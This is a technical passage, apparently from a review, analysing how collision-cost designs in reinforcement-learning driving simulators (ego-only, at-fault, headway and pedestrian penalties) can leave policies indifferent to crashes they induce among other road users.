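The crash can happen in the simulator only if the following drivers can fail, through slow reactions, short gaps or both. But a policy can learn the cut-in that causes the crash without ever experiencing the crash. With an ego-only cost, the cut-in earns the same reward whether a following driver reacts in a tenth of a second or in two seconds. The reaction time affects only whether the crash happens in the simulator, where it could be counted. A policy can therefore finish training without a single collision among the other cars and still have learned a manoeuvre that would cause one among slower drivers.

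### Why common simulators hide the crash

In log replay, recorded cars neither react nor hit each other, so when the ego vehicle cuts in, F drives into it at 10 m/s and G never hits F. The resulting penalty may make a policy less likely to cut in than training in reactive traffic would, which would incidentally protect F and G.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how badly replay works when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. They used a planner to generate alternative ego paths for scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. The new paths included lane changes, different turns and changes of speed. The researchers filtered them by rule and by hand to keep those that put pressure on the surrounding traffic but left it a reasonable way to avoid a crash. When the other vehicles repeated their recordings, at least one hit the ego vehicle in 83% of the 2,636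 scenes. In 98% of the scenes, the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and heading, fell below half a second. These figures are high partly because the researchers were looking for scenes in which replay would fail.

The same benchmark scores simulators on an "agent-agent collision rate", the share of other vehicles that are in collision with each other at each step. This penalises a simulator whose cars avoid the ego vehicle by hitting their neighbours. The metric also shows that crashes among other vehicles are simple to count, but the count alone would not identify which ones the ego vehicle caused. Zhang and colleagues use the rate to judge the simulated traffic, not to train a driver.

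Rule-based traffic does react, but usually too well. The Intelligent Driver Model's formula has no reaction delay. If G braked as hard as F but one 0.1 s step later, it would close only 1 m of its 15 m gap. G would also be unlikely to follow that closely. With a typical time gap of 1.5 s, the model keeps more than 45 m between cars at 30 m/s, and at that distance G could brake 4.5 s late and still not hit F.

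An early highway study, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019), used another rule, the Krauss model, for human-driven cars in the traffic simulator SUMO. In its usual form, the model lets a car go only as fast as it could still stop safely behind the car ahead. It includes a reaction time, but every driver leaves enough room for it. The study also compared its policy with a mathematically optimal one in a simplified setting where the other cars held constant speeds, so, as in log replay, a car behind could not make room for a cut-in.

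The choice of traffic model can change the crash record even when the ego vehicle's driving stays the same. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replayed recorded human drives as the ego vehicle on nuPlan's val14 test. Among recorded traffic, the drives scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The score fell to 85.6 when rule-based cars replaced the recorded ones, because the surrounding cars no longer behaved as they had during the original drives.

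Traffic driven by a learned model can fail in more ways. *PredictionNet* (Kamenev, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network trained on real driving to move every car in a simulation. The cars were in collision in 4.1% of time steps, and in 5.3% when the researchers made random cars brake hard. Such a simulation can produce crashes like the one between F and G, but many of its crashes would be model errors that no driver would make. A cost that counted every crash would teach the policy about the model's errors as well as about driving.

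Self-play falls somewhere in between. Sisask and colleagues train some copies of the agent with almost no collision penalty, so some following vehicles fail to brake because they lack an incentive rather than because they react slowly.

### Indirect evidence of aggressive driving

No published experiment appears to have trained the same driving policy with and without a cost for crashes among other vehicles and counted those crashes. The claim that ego-only costs lead to induced crashes therefore rests on argument and indirect evidence. A direct test would need two policies that differ only in that cost, traffic with realistic delays and following distances, and a rerun of each crash to check whether the ego vehicle caused it.

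The closest thing to a controlled comparison concerns the ego vehicle's own collisions. Jaeger and colleagues give a planner one point for each percent of its route it completes. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point. This deters crashes on long routes, because the planner loses the reward for the rest of the route. But scenes in nuPlan last only 15 s, and a planner can finish its route before the scene ends. After that, a collision barely reduces its reward.

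Jaeger and colleagues found that planners trained this way "would behave aggressively to foster short-term progress" and put less weight on avoiding collisions. They fixed this with a bonus for every step the planner survives, giving 60 of the 100 points for survival and 40 for the route. Each of the 150 steps is then worth 0.4 points, so a crash after ten seconds forfeits 20 points even if the route is complete. They mention the aggressive driving in passing and give no crash rates for it. Still, the remark supports a central part of the indifference argument, that a policy becomes less careful about a crash as the crash forfeits less reward. The planner loses no reward for a crash between F and G at any point in the trip, and the survival bonus does not change that.

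Other evidence comes from how policies behave around drivers who can avoid them. Sisask and colleagues attributed some of their policy's failures to relying too much on others' cooperation. On CARLA routes, the policy also sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The ego vehicle and the oncoming one braked in time, but then neither moved, leaving the ego vehicle blocked. An ego-only collision cost is zero in this case, even though the oncoming driver had to make an emergency stop. Three of the policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles on CARLA happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane, and an ego-only cost would have penalized those in training.

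The same policy also tends to change lanes late. In 128 constructed situations, the car started in the wrong lane for its turn. It reached the correct lane before turning in all but one, but for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand. A late change leaves less time to wait for a suitable gap. The test recorded whether the car turned from the correct lane, but not how the lane change affected vehicles already in that lane.

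An older experiment shows a policy using its own speed to control another driver. Kamenev and colleagues trained a car to follow a lead car while a neighbour tried to move into the space between them. The policy controlled only the ego vehicle's acceleration. If the neighbour got in, the episode ended with a penalty of 1, the same as for a collision. The policy learned to speed up and close the gap before the neighbour could enter. The neighbour got in front in 2% of the tests, against 88% for an ordinary adaptive cruise control and 56% for a version that only imitated human drivers. Kamenev and colleagues report ten test runs, which cannot give 2% or 88% if each run counts once, so the exact figures are doubtful, though the difference is large.

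The policy learned this behaviour because the reward treated another driver's lane change as a failure, not because of a collision cost. The result does show that reinforcement learning can find ways to make others give way when the reward favours it. The reward did not include the effect on the neighbour. A driver who has started to pull out and finds the gap closing may brake or swerve back, and a car behind could then hit them. Such a crash could not happen in training, because each episode had only three cars and no traffic behind the neighbour.

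Makantasis and colleagues noticed the general problem early and called their own driving policy selfish, because each vehicle that follows it pursues its own goals and disregards the others. They worried about its effect on traffic flow and added safety rules meant to keep the automated vehicle from being responsible for an accident.

### Does the ego vehicle's own risk deter it?

The main objection to the indifference argument is that a tight cut-in also endangers the ego vehicle, whose own collision cost then deters it. This objection has real force for the cut-in in the three-car example. F avoids the ego vehicle if its driver reacts within 1.67 s, and G avoids F if its driver reacts within 1.5 s of F braking. Because these limits are close, the ego vehicle's own risk would be a fair guide to G's risk if all drivers had similar reaction times, and a policy that avoided risk to the ego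 vehicle would mostly avoid endangering G.

The link between the ego vehicle's safety and that of the traffic behind it weakens when the ego vehicle can choose its gap. Suppose it enters 35 m ahead of F, the vehicle behind it, instead of 25 m. F's driver now has 2.67 s to react, so the ego vehicle is much safer. But if F still reacts after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the limit on the reaction delay of G, the vehicle behind F, remains 1.5 s, because it depends on the speed F loses and the gap between F and G. If G reacts after 1.8 s, it still hits F at 6 m/s.

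The extra room helps G only if F's driver uses it. F could brake at 3 m/s² instead of 6 and still end up 8.3 m behind the ego vehicle. If G then brakes at 6 m/s² after the same 1.8 s delay, it stops gaining on F when it is 5.3 m behind. The ego vehicle's caution may therefore protect the cars further back, but this depends on F's driver, whom the policy does not control and whose braking the cost does not measure.

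Raising the collision penalty has the same limitation. It makes the policy accept less risk of colliding with the car directly behind, but the policy could reduce that risk by leaving more room or by choosing moments when that car's driver is likely to respond. The higher penalty gives it no incentive to check whether the next driver back is alert.

A policy can take advantage of drivers who make room only if it learns which drivers tend to do so. It is unclear how well a policy could learn this among real people. Learning it is easier in self-play or rule-based traffic, where the other cars behave in much the same way throughout training.

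### Penalties for the gap behind

Some rewards penalise an unsafe gap to the vehicle behind the ego vehicle as well as contact. Two common measures are time to collision, defined above, and headway, the time the following car would need to cover the gap at its own speed. In the example, F's time to collision at the cut-in is 2.5 s and its headway is 0.83 s.

The difference between headway and time to collision shows when the ego vehicle cuts in 25 m ahead of F at 30 m/s instead of 20 m/s. F then has no need to brake. Its headway is still 0.83 s, but there is no time to collision because F is not closing on the ego vehicle. A headway term penalises both cut-ins equally at first, while a time-to-collision term penalises only the slower one. However, a time-to-collision term does not penalise a car that follows steadily at 5 m, even though that car could not stop in time if the car ahead braked.

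Jaeger and colleagues check time to collision by projecting every vehicle forward one second at constant speed, in five steps of 0.2 s. If the ego vehicle's box overlaps another, the planner's reward for progress is halved. In nuPlan, the halving lasts until the end of the episode after one violation. The penalty would not apply in the three-car example, because F's time to collision with the ego vehicle reaches its minimum, about 1.5 s, just after F starts to brake. With the same reactions, the ego vehicle would have to enter less than about 21 m ahead of F to trigger the penalty. The same calculation applied to F and G would give a warning about a second before they hit, but the check covers only overlaps with the ego vehicle.

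A headway penalty is part of the reward in Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, where a planner learns to drive on a highway. Besides a penalty of 20 for a collision, it includes a risk term for the headway to the car in front and another for the car behind:

$$r_{\text{risk}} = -0.5\,e^{-h_{\text{front}}} - 0.5\,e^{-h_{\text{rear}}},$$

where $h$ is the headway in seconds. The published formula has no minus sign in the exponents, which would make the penalty grow with distance. The accompanying text calls it a negative exponential, so the version above is presumably what the researchers meant.

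On this reading, F's presence reduces the ego vehicle's reward by 0.22 per step at the cut-in, and by 0.36 once F has slowed and is 6.7 m behind. The planner also receives up to 1.5 per step for speed, in proportion to its speed relative to the limit. If the limit is 120 km/h, a penalty of 0.36 cancels the reward for driving 8 m/s faster. This discourages pulling in close ahead of someone for a small gain, but the penalty is small compared with the one for a collision, and it shrinks once the ego vehicle speeds up and the gap opens again.

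Hu and colleagues tested a learned planner in two emergencies: a truck cutting in 15 m ahead, and a car 10 m ahead braking hard. The planner learned to escape both by moving into the next lane. Its risk penalty was lower than a standard PPO planner's, by 28% in the truck case and 4% in the braking case. But the penalty was higher than that of a rule-based planner that chose lane changes with MOBIL, a rule that checks how hard the new follower would have to brake. These results suggest that the learned planner would incur the risk penalty to escape a collision. It had fewer collisions than the rule-based planner, so it was not simply more reckless. The reported penalty combines the gaps in front and behind, so it does not show how close the planner came to the cars it moved in front of.

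Neither measure includes G. A penalty on the gap behind the ego vehicle can make the policy leave F more room, which lets F brake gently and so reduces the danger to G. But once F is at a safe distance, the penalty is the same whether G is 15 m or 50 m behind F, and whether or not G's driver is paying attention.

A planner's observations can limit it as much as its cost does. The planner in Hu and colleagues receives the positions and speeds of six vehicles, one ahead and one behind in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane. After the cut-in, F is the car behind in its lane, and G is not among the six. If this planner were penalised for G's crash, it could not link the penalty to anything it observed. Roach, an earlier CARLA planner that Jaeger and colleagues built on, had a view reaching only 8 m behind the car, so even F would have been out of sight. Jaeger and colleagues extended the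 view to 50 m behind and let the planner choose its own lane outside junctions, and its collisions with vehicles fell by about a third. At the moment of the cut-in, G's front bumper would be about 47 m from the centre of the ego vehicle, barely inside that view.

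## Pedestrians and cyclists in the collision cost

Unlike the occupants of cars F and G, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users have no bodywork around them to absorb a crash. Even when the ego vehicle hits one of them, the collision cost may omit the contact or penalize it like a scraped bumper. Simulated people may also follow fixed paths, so the policy never learns how people respond to a car. The ego vehicle can also harm people without touching them, by making them jump back or wait, or by hiding them from another driver.

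### The price of hitting a person

Sisask and colleagues list collision penalties for hitting other vehicles and the road border but not pedestrians, although pedestrians cross the road in their training scenes. Cyclists are partly covered, because some of the vehicles the policy drives are the size of a bicycle, and hitting one counts as a vehicle collision. The code may still penalise contact with pedestrians, but the researchers report only that the policy receives no "pedestrian-interaction reward".

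The policy avoided most pedestrians. In 64 constructed situations, a person walked over a crosswalk along a fixed path as the car approached. The car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the person in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%, or about ten cases. On the CARLA routes, it hit one pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just ahead of it. The policy receives properties of an object such as size and speed, but not its class, so it may have carried over the caution it learned around bicycles to pedestrians.

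Other rewards include pedestrians but penalise hitting them no more than hitting anything else. Jaeger and colleagues subtract one point for a collision, whatever the ego vehicle hits. In the earlier example with the weights of Cornelisse and colleagues, a manoeuvre that saved half a second was worthwhile at a collision risk of up to about 4.6%. With the same penalty for all collisions, that limit is the same for hitting a bumper as for hitting a person stepping off the kerb.

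*SHRED*, published in October 2026, doubles a car's collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian. In the half-second example, doubling the penalty would lower the acceptable risk to 2.3%. Lowering it to one in ten thousand would take a penalty about 460 times the original. The multiplier for a cyclist appears to be one, so hitting a cyclist would carry the same penalty as hitting another car. No reported experiment changes the multiplier alone, so its effect on driving is unknown.

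A policy trained with the same collision cost for pedestrians and vehicles will not necessarily hit many people. On the CARLA benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues used, their planner had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.01, compared with 0.45 for the older planner Roach. Their planner's vehicle collision rate was 0.36. These rates also depend on how often each kind of conflict arises, so they do not show that the planner drove more carefully around people than around vehicles.

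### Who is at fault when the ego vehicle touches a person

Many benchmarks count a collision only if the ego vehicle is at fault, which they usually decide from the positions and movements of the two parties. Under the general rule that Distelzweig and colleagues use, the ego vehicle is at fault for a sideways contact only if it was changing lanes. If a car drove over a crosswalk in front of a pedestrian who then walked into its door, the car would not be at fault under that rule.

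Distelzweig and colleagues close this loophole by treating every contact with a vulnerable road user as the ego vehicle's fault. Any such contact reduces the scene's score to zero. Taken literally, the rule also covers a cyclist who rides into the back of a stationary ego vehicle. That can easily happen in their benchmark, where pedestrians and cyclists repeat recorded paths and will walk or ride into a car stopped where the road was empty in the recording. The benchmark combines these contacts with other at-fault collisions in a single measure, so its results don't show how often a planner hits people.

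In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) adopt a narrower rule that counts a sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as at fault. They apply it to six driving models that plan a path from camera images. The researchers inserted a pedestrian into every relevant image of real scenes, at a point the ego vehicle would reach within half a second to two seconds. They then scored each model's plans for the original and edited scenes against the inserted pedestrian to measure how much the model's reaction helped.

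Reacting to an inserted object usually made the models' plans only slightly safer. Four of the models had trained on the dataset that supplied 3,228 of the scenes. When a pedestrian walked into the car's path in those scenes, reacting raised each of these models' share of safe plans by less than one percentage point. Even in the best result for any model and any inserted object, about 62% of the plans were unsafe. The two models that write out their reasoning often recognised the pedestrian in it but mostly failed to act on this. A short period of further training on edited scenes made one of the other models brake much harder.

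Contact with people affects the test score under both fault rules, but it changes what a policy learns only if the designer also includes it in the training reward.

### Pedestrians on fixed paths

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars respond to the ego vehicle, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Jaeger and colleagues trained their planner in a mixture of this mode and full log replay, so no pedestrian responded to it during training. They name pedestrians as a source of its remaining failures and suspect that pedestrians are hard to handle because they are small and move flexibly. They also attribute some collisions to non-reactive road users in general.

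Pedestrians' small size is a plausible cause of the failures, because the planner receives the scene as an image with two pixels per metre, in which a person half a metre wide covers about one pixel. Pedestrians and cyclists also follow fixed paths, so some of the failures may be collisions that a real person would have prevented by stopping.

A policy can also learn to rely on people never hesitating. Suppose an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s plans to pass 1 m behind a person crossing at 1.4 m/s. If the person stops one second before the car arrives, they will be 0.4 m inside its path. The car is 10 m away and needs 8.3 m to stop at 6 m/s², so it has to start braking within 0.17 s. A person on a fixed path never stops, so passing close behind is always safe. Sisask and colleagues also use fixed paths, which may be one reason their policy so often passed behind people.

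*SHRED* trains pedestrians and cyclists alongside the cars instead of having them follow fixed paths. A pedestrian chooses among 50 actions, including an immediate stop. It receives a reward for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions, walking too fast and being on the road outside a crosswalk. The driving policy therefore encounters people who wait at the kerb, give way or occasionally jaywalk.

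The resulting planner scored 67.5 out of 100 on the 80 official scenes of InterPlan, which adds jaywalkers, roadworks and other difficult situations to nuPlan. A version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the two versions scored 70.1 and 66.7 respectively. Both had the same vehicle rewards, so the doubled penalty does not explain the difference. But the higher-scoring version was trained with cyclists as well as learned pedestrians, and InterPlan also tests overtaking and dense lane changes, so the gain may not come mainly from safer behaviour around people.

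A policy trained with learned pedestrians could come to rely on people getting out of its way, just as it can learn to rely on other drivers braking. A pedestrian on a fixed path walks into a car that fails to yield, and the car is penalized if its reward covers pedestrians. A learned pedestrian has its own collision penalty and may stop instead, in which case the car receives no penalty. *SHRED* may limit this by giving pedestrians a collision penalty between 0.5 and 2, compared with 2 to 4 for cars. That should make pedestrians less inclined to give way, although a real crash is far more dangerous for the pedestrian. The researchers warn that richer conventions about right of way may not emerge from their rewards, and they have not tested the planner on real roads.

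### Waiting and jumping back

Sisask and colleagues also ran their 64 crosswalk situations with the person waiting at the side of the road to cross. Their policy stopped in 39% of cases and drove past in the rest, where its cost was zero.

The reward favours driving past a person who is waiting to cross. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 s to cross a lane 3.5 m wide. If yielding delays the ego vehicle by only those 2.5 s, the return on a nine-second trip falls from 0.405 to 0.315 under the weights of Cornelisse and colleagues. The reward does not include the pedestrian's own delay. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for passing people who are waiting to cross, which would add this delay to the cost. The simulator would then have to distinguish people waiting to cross from people standing on the pavement.

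A pedestrian in *SHRED* can stop at once but cannot jump back, because its speed cannot fall below zero. Turning round takes about 1.6 s at its fastest turning rate. *SHRED* derives thresholds for abrupt pedestrian movements from recorded data but gives them no weight in training. Even with a weight, the penalty for having to stop would go to the pedestrian, not to the driver who forced the stop.

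### A pedestrian hidden by the ego vehicle

Consider a road with two lanes in the same direction, each 3.5 m wide. The ego vehicle, in the lane next to the kerb, stops at a crosswalk to let a person cross. The person steps out at 1.4 m/s. A second car is approaching in the other lane at 14 m/s (50 km/h), on course to hit the person in the middle of that lane. The ego vehicle blocks their view of each other.

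The second car covers 10 m for every metre that the person walks. The line from its driver to the person therefore shifts sideways by 1 m for every 10 m it runs forward. If both cars are 2 m wide and keep to the middle of their lanes, the driver sits 2.5 m to the side of the ego vehicle's nearest edge. The person comes into view when the line of sight just clears the ego vehicle's front corner. If the ego vehicle has stopped $s$ metres before the person's path, this happens when the second car is

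$$D = 25 + s$$

metres away. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the second car needs 30.3 m to stop.

| What the ego vehicle does | Distance at which the second driver sees the person | Result | Ego-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Not applicable | Person waits at the kerb | 0 |
| Stops 2 m short | 27 m | Second car hits the person at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) | 0 |
| Stops 6 m short | 31 m | Second car stops 0.7 m short | 0 |
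| Stops 10 m short | 35 m | Second car stops 4.7 m short | 0 |

An alert pedestrian might still escape in the second row, because the pedestrian and the second car come into each other's view about 1.2 s before the pedestrian reaches the car's path. Most people would also put much of the blame on a driver who passes a car stopped at a crosswalk. But the ego vehicle could have prevented the crash by stopping 8 m earlier, with almost no loss of time, and its cost gives it no incentive to do so. Unless the cost includes a penalty for failing to yield, the policy gets its highest return by driving on.

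The fault rules for vulnerable road users do not help here, because the ego vehicle never touches the person. The doubled penalty in *SHRED* would apply to the second car. Penalizing the ego vehicle for this crash would make stopping 2 m short a bad choice, but the policy could avoid the penalty just as well by never yielding. Stopping 10 m short would become the best choice only if the ego vehicle were also penalized for making the person wait. Researchers have also applied social value orientation, an angle that sets how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards, to cars that meet pedestrians. It could account for both the injury and the wait if delay and injury by any vehicle lowered the pedestrian's reward.

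Many simulators cannot produce this crash because they give each vehicle full information about the scene. In a comparison of driving simulators, Distelzweig and colleagues note that nuPlan, GPUDrive and PufferDrive (which Sisask and colleagues adapted) do this. In these simulators, the second car would detect the person as soon as they left the kerb, from more than 50 m away, and would have room to stop in every row of the table. Waymax can hide objects that are out of a vehicle's line of sight.

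## At-fault collision costs

An at-fault collision cost penalises the ego vehicle for a contact only if a fixed rule attributes that contact to the ego vehicle. Let $K_{0j}$ again be 1 if the ego vehicle collides with vehicle $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi_j$ be 1 if the rule puts the ego vehicle at fault for that collision. The cost is

$$c_{\text{fault}} = w_{\text{coll}} \sum_j \phi_j\,K_{0j}.$$

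If every $\phi_j$ equals 1, the sum counts all of the ego vehicle's collisions, as an ego-only cost does. An at-fault cost therefore never exceeds the ego-only cost, and it is still zero for a crash between two other cars.

Many researchers apply a fault rule only when they score a finished policy. Distelzweig and colleagues, and Cornelisse and colleagues in their 2026 follow-up, penalize every collision during training and then report at-fault collisions. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fault rule in the training reward.

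### Why designers stopped counting every contact

Fault rules address a problem with log replay. Suppose a human driver travelled at 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind at the same speed. In the simulator, a policy replaces the human and drives at 13 m/s. The recorded car behind keeps its speed, so it closes the gap at 2 m/s and hits the ego vehicle after 7.5 s, before a nine-second clip ends.

To finish that clip without a contact, the policy must average within about 1.7 m/s of the recorded speed. It also cannot stop for a pedestrian whom the human driver passed, unless the car behind also stopped in the recording. Penalizing every contact therefore trains the policy to keep pace with the recording.

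*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested a planner on public roads around Las Vegas, describes policies with an "excessive fear of rear collisions". It also reports that training among simple reactive cars can produce the opposite error, a policy with "no fear of rear collisions", presumably because those cars nearly always brake in time. A cost that excludes rear collisions corrects the first error, but it removes the penalty in all traffic, including traffic that could have taught the policy a sensible amount of caution.

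Policies adapt to the recorded traffic they train in. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly among recorded cars, with a penalty of 1 for any collision. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy drove the other vehicles.

### The nuPlan and NAVSIM categories

The most common fault rule comes from nuPlan. The benchmarks NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans among recorded road users, and BehaviorBench, by Distelzweig and colleagues, each use their own version. The table shows BehaviorBench's thresholds beside the NAVSIM criteria as Theodoridis and colleagues describe them. In NAVSIM, the first row that applies determines whether the ego vehicle is at fault.

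| Situation at contact | BehaviorBench | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stopped | Not at fault (speed below 0.1 m/s) | Not at fault (speed at most 0.05 m/s) |
| Other road user stopped | At fault | At fault |
| Rear | Other is in a 30° sector behind: at fault only during a lane change | Other's centre is more than 150° from the ego vehicle's heading, seen from the rear axle: not at fault |
| Front | Other is in a 60° cone ahead and the gap is closing faster than 0.5 m/s: at fault | Front edge of the ego vehicle touches the other: at fault |
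| Side | All remaining contacts: at fault only during a lane change | At fault if the ego vehicle occupies more than one lane or has a corner off the drivable area |

BehaviorBench counts the ego vehicle as changing lanes only when it overlaps at least two of the map's lane polylines (the chains of points that represent lanes) and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 m relative to its heading. It requires both conditions so that a car doesn't count as changing lanes just because the road is curved or narrow.

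The exemption for a stopped ego vehicle protects a car waiting in a queue, which cannot avoid being hit from behind. But the exemption depends only on the ego vehicle's speed at the moment of contact. An ego vehicle that enters a junction at 3 m/s and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops within half a second and 0.75 m. If a crossing car then hits it, the ego vehicle does not count as at fault, although it is blocking the other car's lane.

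Counting a collision as at fault is easiest to justify when the ego vehicle hits a stopped road user, because only the ego vehicle was moving. Front contacts can be justified similarly, because a driver should leave enough room to stop behind whatever is ahead. Neither category makes an exception for a car that has only just moved into the ego vehicle's path. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that some recorded cars cut into the ego vehicle's lane so abruptly that avoiding them is almost physically impossible. Their test still counts such a contact as at fault if the other car is in front at impact.

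The cone ahead of the ego vehicle also includes some contacts that look more like side contacts. If both cars are 5 m long and 2 m wide and the angle is measured between their centres, a car scraping along the ego vehicle's side lies inside the 60° cone once its centre is about 3.5 m ahead of the ego vehicle's centre. The ego vehicle can therefore be at fault when another car merges too early and the last metre of its tail hits the ego vehicle's front corner.

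The ego vehicle is usually not blamed for being hit from behind, because the following driver can see the car ahead and choose the distance, while the driver in front has little control over either. Under log replay, the following car also cannot brake in response to the ego vehicle. BehaviorBench makes an exception if the ego vehicle is still changing lanes, while NAVSIM makes none. The width of BehaviorBench's rear sector does not affect who is at fault, because rear and side contacts follow the same lane-change test.

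The side rule puts the ego vehicle at fault when it has left its lane, which is reasonable on a road with parallel lanes but works badly at junctions. Under BehaviorBench's rule, a car that fails to give way and is hit in the side by a crossing car is not at fault if it stayed in its lane. The benchmark does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so no other term covers the failure to give way.

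The rule also needs a lane map, which one of the two datasets used by Theodoridis and colleagues lacks. On that dataset, they never count a side contact with a vehicle as at fault. Counting all of them would change the outcome of at most one in 12,540 predictions per model, but their scenes place the hazard directly ahead of the car, so side contacts were bound to be rare.

### What a fault finding does to the score

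Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, describe how NAVSIM turns these categories into points. The first version of its score is

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

The no at-fault collision score (NC) is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after one with a static object and 1 otherwise. Being hit from behind by a recorded car does not lower NC. Drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The other terms reward progress (EP), a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

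The time-to-collision term projects the ego vehicle one second ahead at constant speed and heading and applies the same fault rules to any projected overlap. A near miss from behind is therefore penalized no more than a contact from behind. Under replay, this stops the term from penalizing a plan for driving slower than the recording. However, it also means the score does not measure how closely the ego vehicle pulls in ahead of others, unless the ego vehicle is still straddling two lanes.

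In BehaviorBench, the fault rule may matter less than it appears to. An at-fault collision sets the scene's score to zero, but any collision ends the episode, and an ego vehicle that has not reached its goal also scores zero. Read literally, these rules give zero to an ego vehicle hit from behind halfway along its route, regardless of fault. The fault rule would then affect only the at-fault collision rate, which is reported separately.

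### A distracted driver behind

In the cut-in with cars F and G, if F's driver is looking at a phone and never brakes, F hits the ego vehicle from behind 2.5 s later while moving 10 m/s faster. If the cars weigh the same, the collision severity formula that Cornelisse and colleagues use gives a velocity change of 5.5 m/s for the ego vehicle.

Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes and a following car, F, hits it from behind 2.5 s after the ego vehicle's side first crosses the lane line. An ego-only cost gives the ego vehicle the full collision penalty. NAVSIM's rule gives it no penalty because the contact is at the rear. Under BehaviorBench's rule, the penalty depends on how fast the ego vehicle changed lanes. If it is 2 m wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s, it clears the line after 2 s, so it is fully in its new lane when F hits it and is not at fault. At 0.7 m/s it needs 2.9 s, so it is still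 changing lanes when F hits it and is at fault. A policy trained with this rule could lower its cost by swerving in faster.

The effect of the missing penalty can be calculated from the earlier example, in which the cut-in saves the ego vehicle from waiting behind a lorry and adds 0.036 to its return. If the cut-in comes at the fifth second of a nine-second trip, F's impact comes at 7.5 s, when a penalty of 0.75 has a discounted value of 0.353. The table shows the highest probability of F's driver being distracted at which the cut-in is still worthwhile.

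| After the contact, the ego vehicle | Ego-only cost | Cost that excuses rear contacts |
|---|---|---|
| drives on and still reaches its goal | 10% | No limit |
| disappears and never reaches its goal | 4.7% | 8.8% |

Under the cost that excuses rear contacts, only removal from the scene still deters the policy. A designer with an ego-only cost can also make the penalty ten times larger, which lowers both limits in the first column to about 1%. The same increase doesn't change the second column.

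Excusing the ego vehicle is defensible here, because F's driver was not watching the road and the policy had no information about that. A policy penalised for every collision caused by an inattentive driver might refuse to merge into busy traffic at all. But the policy did choose a cut-in that left F's driver little time to brake. The ego-only cost discouraged that choice by penalising its consequences for the ego vehicle. A rule that excuses rear contacts removes that penalty without replacing it. F's braking also endangers G.

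### Fault in self-play

The system of Qiu and colleagues, called PHASE, uses self-play to simulate highway traffic. One policy controls cars and articulated lorries at speeds up to 40 m/s, and a penalty goes only to the vehicle at fault. For two colliding vehicles $i$ and $j$, the rule is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{I}\left[(p_j - p_i)\cdot h_j > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_j\right],$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the vehicles' positions, $h_j$ is a unit vector along $j$'s heading and $\ell_j$ is $j$'s length. Vehicle $i$ is at fault if $j$ is ahead of it by more than half of $j$'s length, measured along $j$'s heading. The same test with $i$ and $j$ exchanged gives $\phi_j$. If both come out as 0, so that neither vehicle is clearly behind the other, both are at fault.

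For two cars 5 m long, the threshold is 2.5 m. When F runs into the back of the ego vehicle, their centres are 5 m apart and only F incurs the collision cost. In a head-on collision, neither car is behind the other in this sense, so both incur the cost.

Qiu and colleagues call the rule "important for training stability and performance". A plausible reason is that all the vehicles drive almost at random early in self-play, so whether a vehicle is hit from behind depends little on its own actions. Penalizing only the follower gives the feedback to the driver who could most easily have prevented the crash.

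None of the published ablations tests the claim. The researchers evaluated PHASE on 512 recorded scenes from German highways, and then retrained it with one component missing at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Rate of collisions with other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.3% | 0.7% |
| Standard PPO instead of a more cautious variant | 91.9% | 2.9% |
| No balancing between dense and sparse scenes | 87.3% | 3.7% |
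| No gradual change of rewards and scenes | 83.9% | 2.3% |

All four versions include the fault rule. The 2025 self-play method of Cornelisse and others, which penalises every collision, reached a success rate of 26.6% on the same scenes, or 43.7% with PHASE's network. But PHASE also differs from it in its rewards, its handling of hopeless situations and its training schedule, so the gap cannot be attributed to the fault rule. Success means reaching the goal without causing a collision, so the success rate depends on how the researchers assign fault. A direct test would train PHASE twice, penalising only the follower in one run and both vehicles in the other, and compare all collisions regardless of fault.

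The rule has no lane-change test. Suppose the ego vehicle steers into a car alongside it. The ego vehicle's centre is 3 m further forward, and the two cars overlap for 2 m of their length. Because 3 m exceeds the rule's 2.5 m threshold, the other car counts as the follower and receives the whole penalty. BehaviorBench's rule and NAVSIM's would both put the ego vehicle at fault. PHASE raises the collision penalty to 2.69 times its starting value during training, but this has no effect when the fault indicator is zero.

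The rule also changes which vehicles are penalized when the ego vehicle's cut-in makes G run into F. In self-play, an ego-only cost penalizes both F and G. F's penalty gives the policy a reason to brake gently if another car is close behind. PHASE penalizes only G, so the policy still learns to keep its distance from the car ahead, which is the better of the two habits, but it no longer learns to protect a careless follower.

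### How far at-fault and total rates diverge

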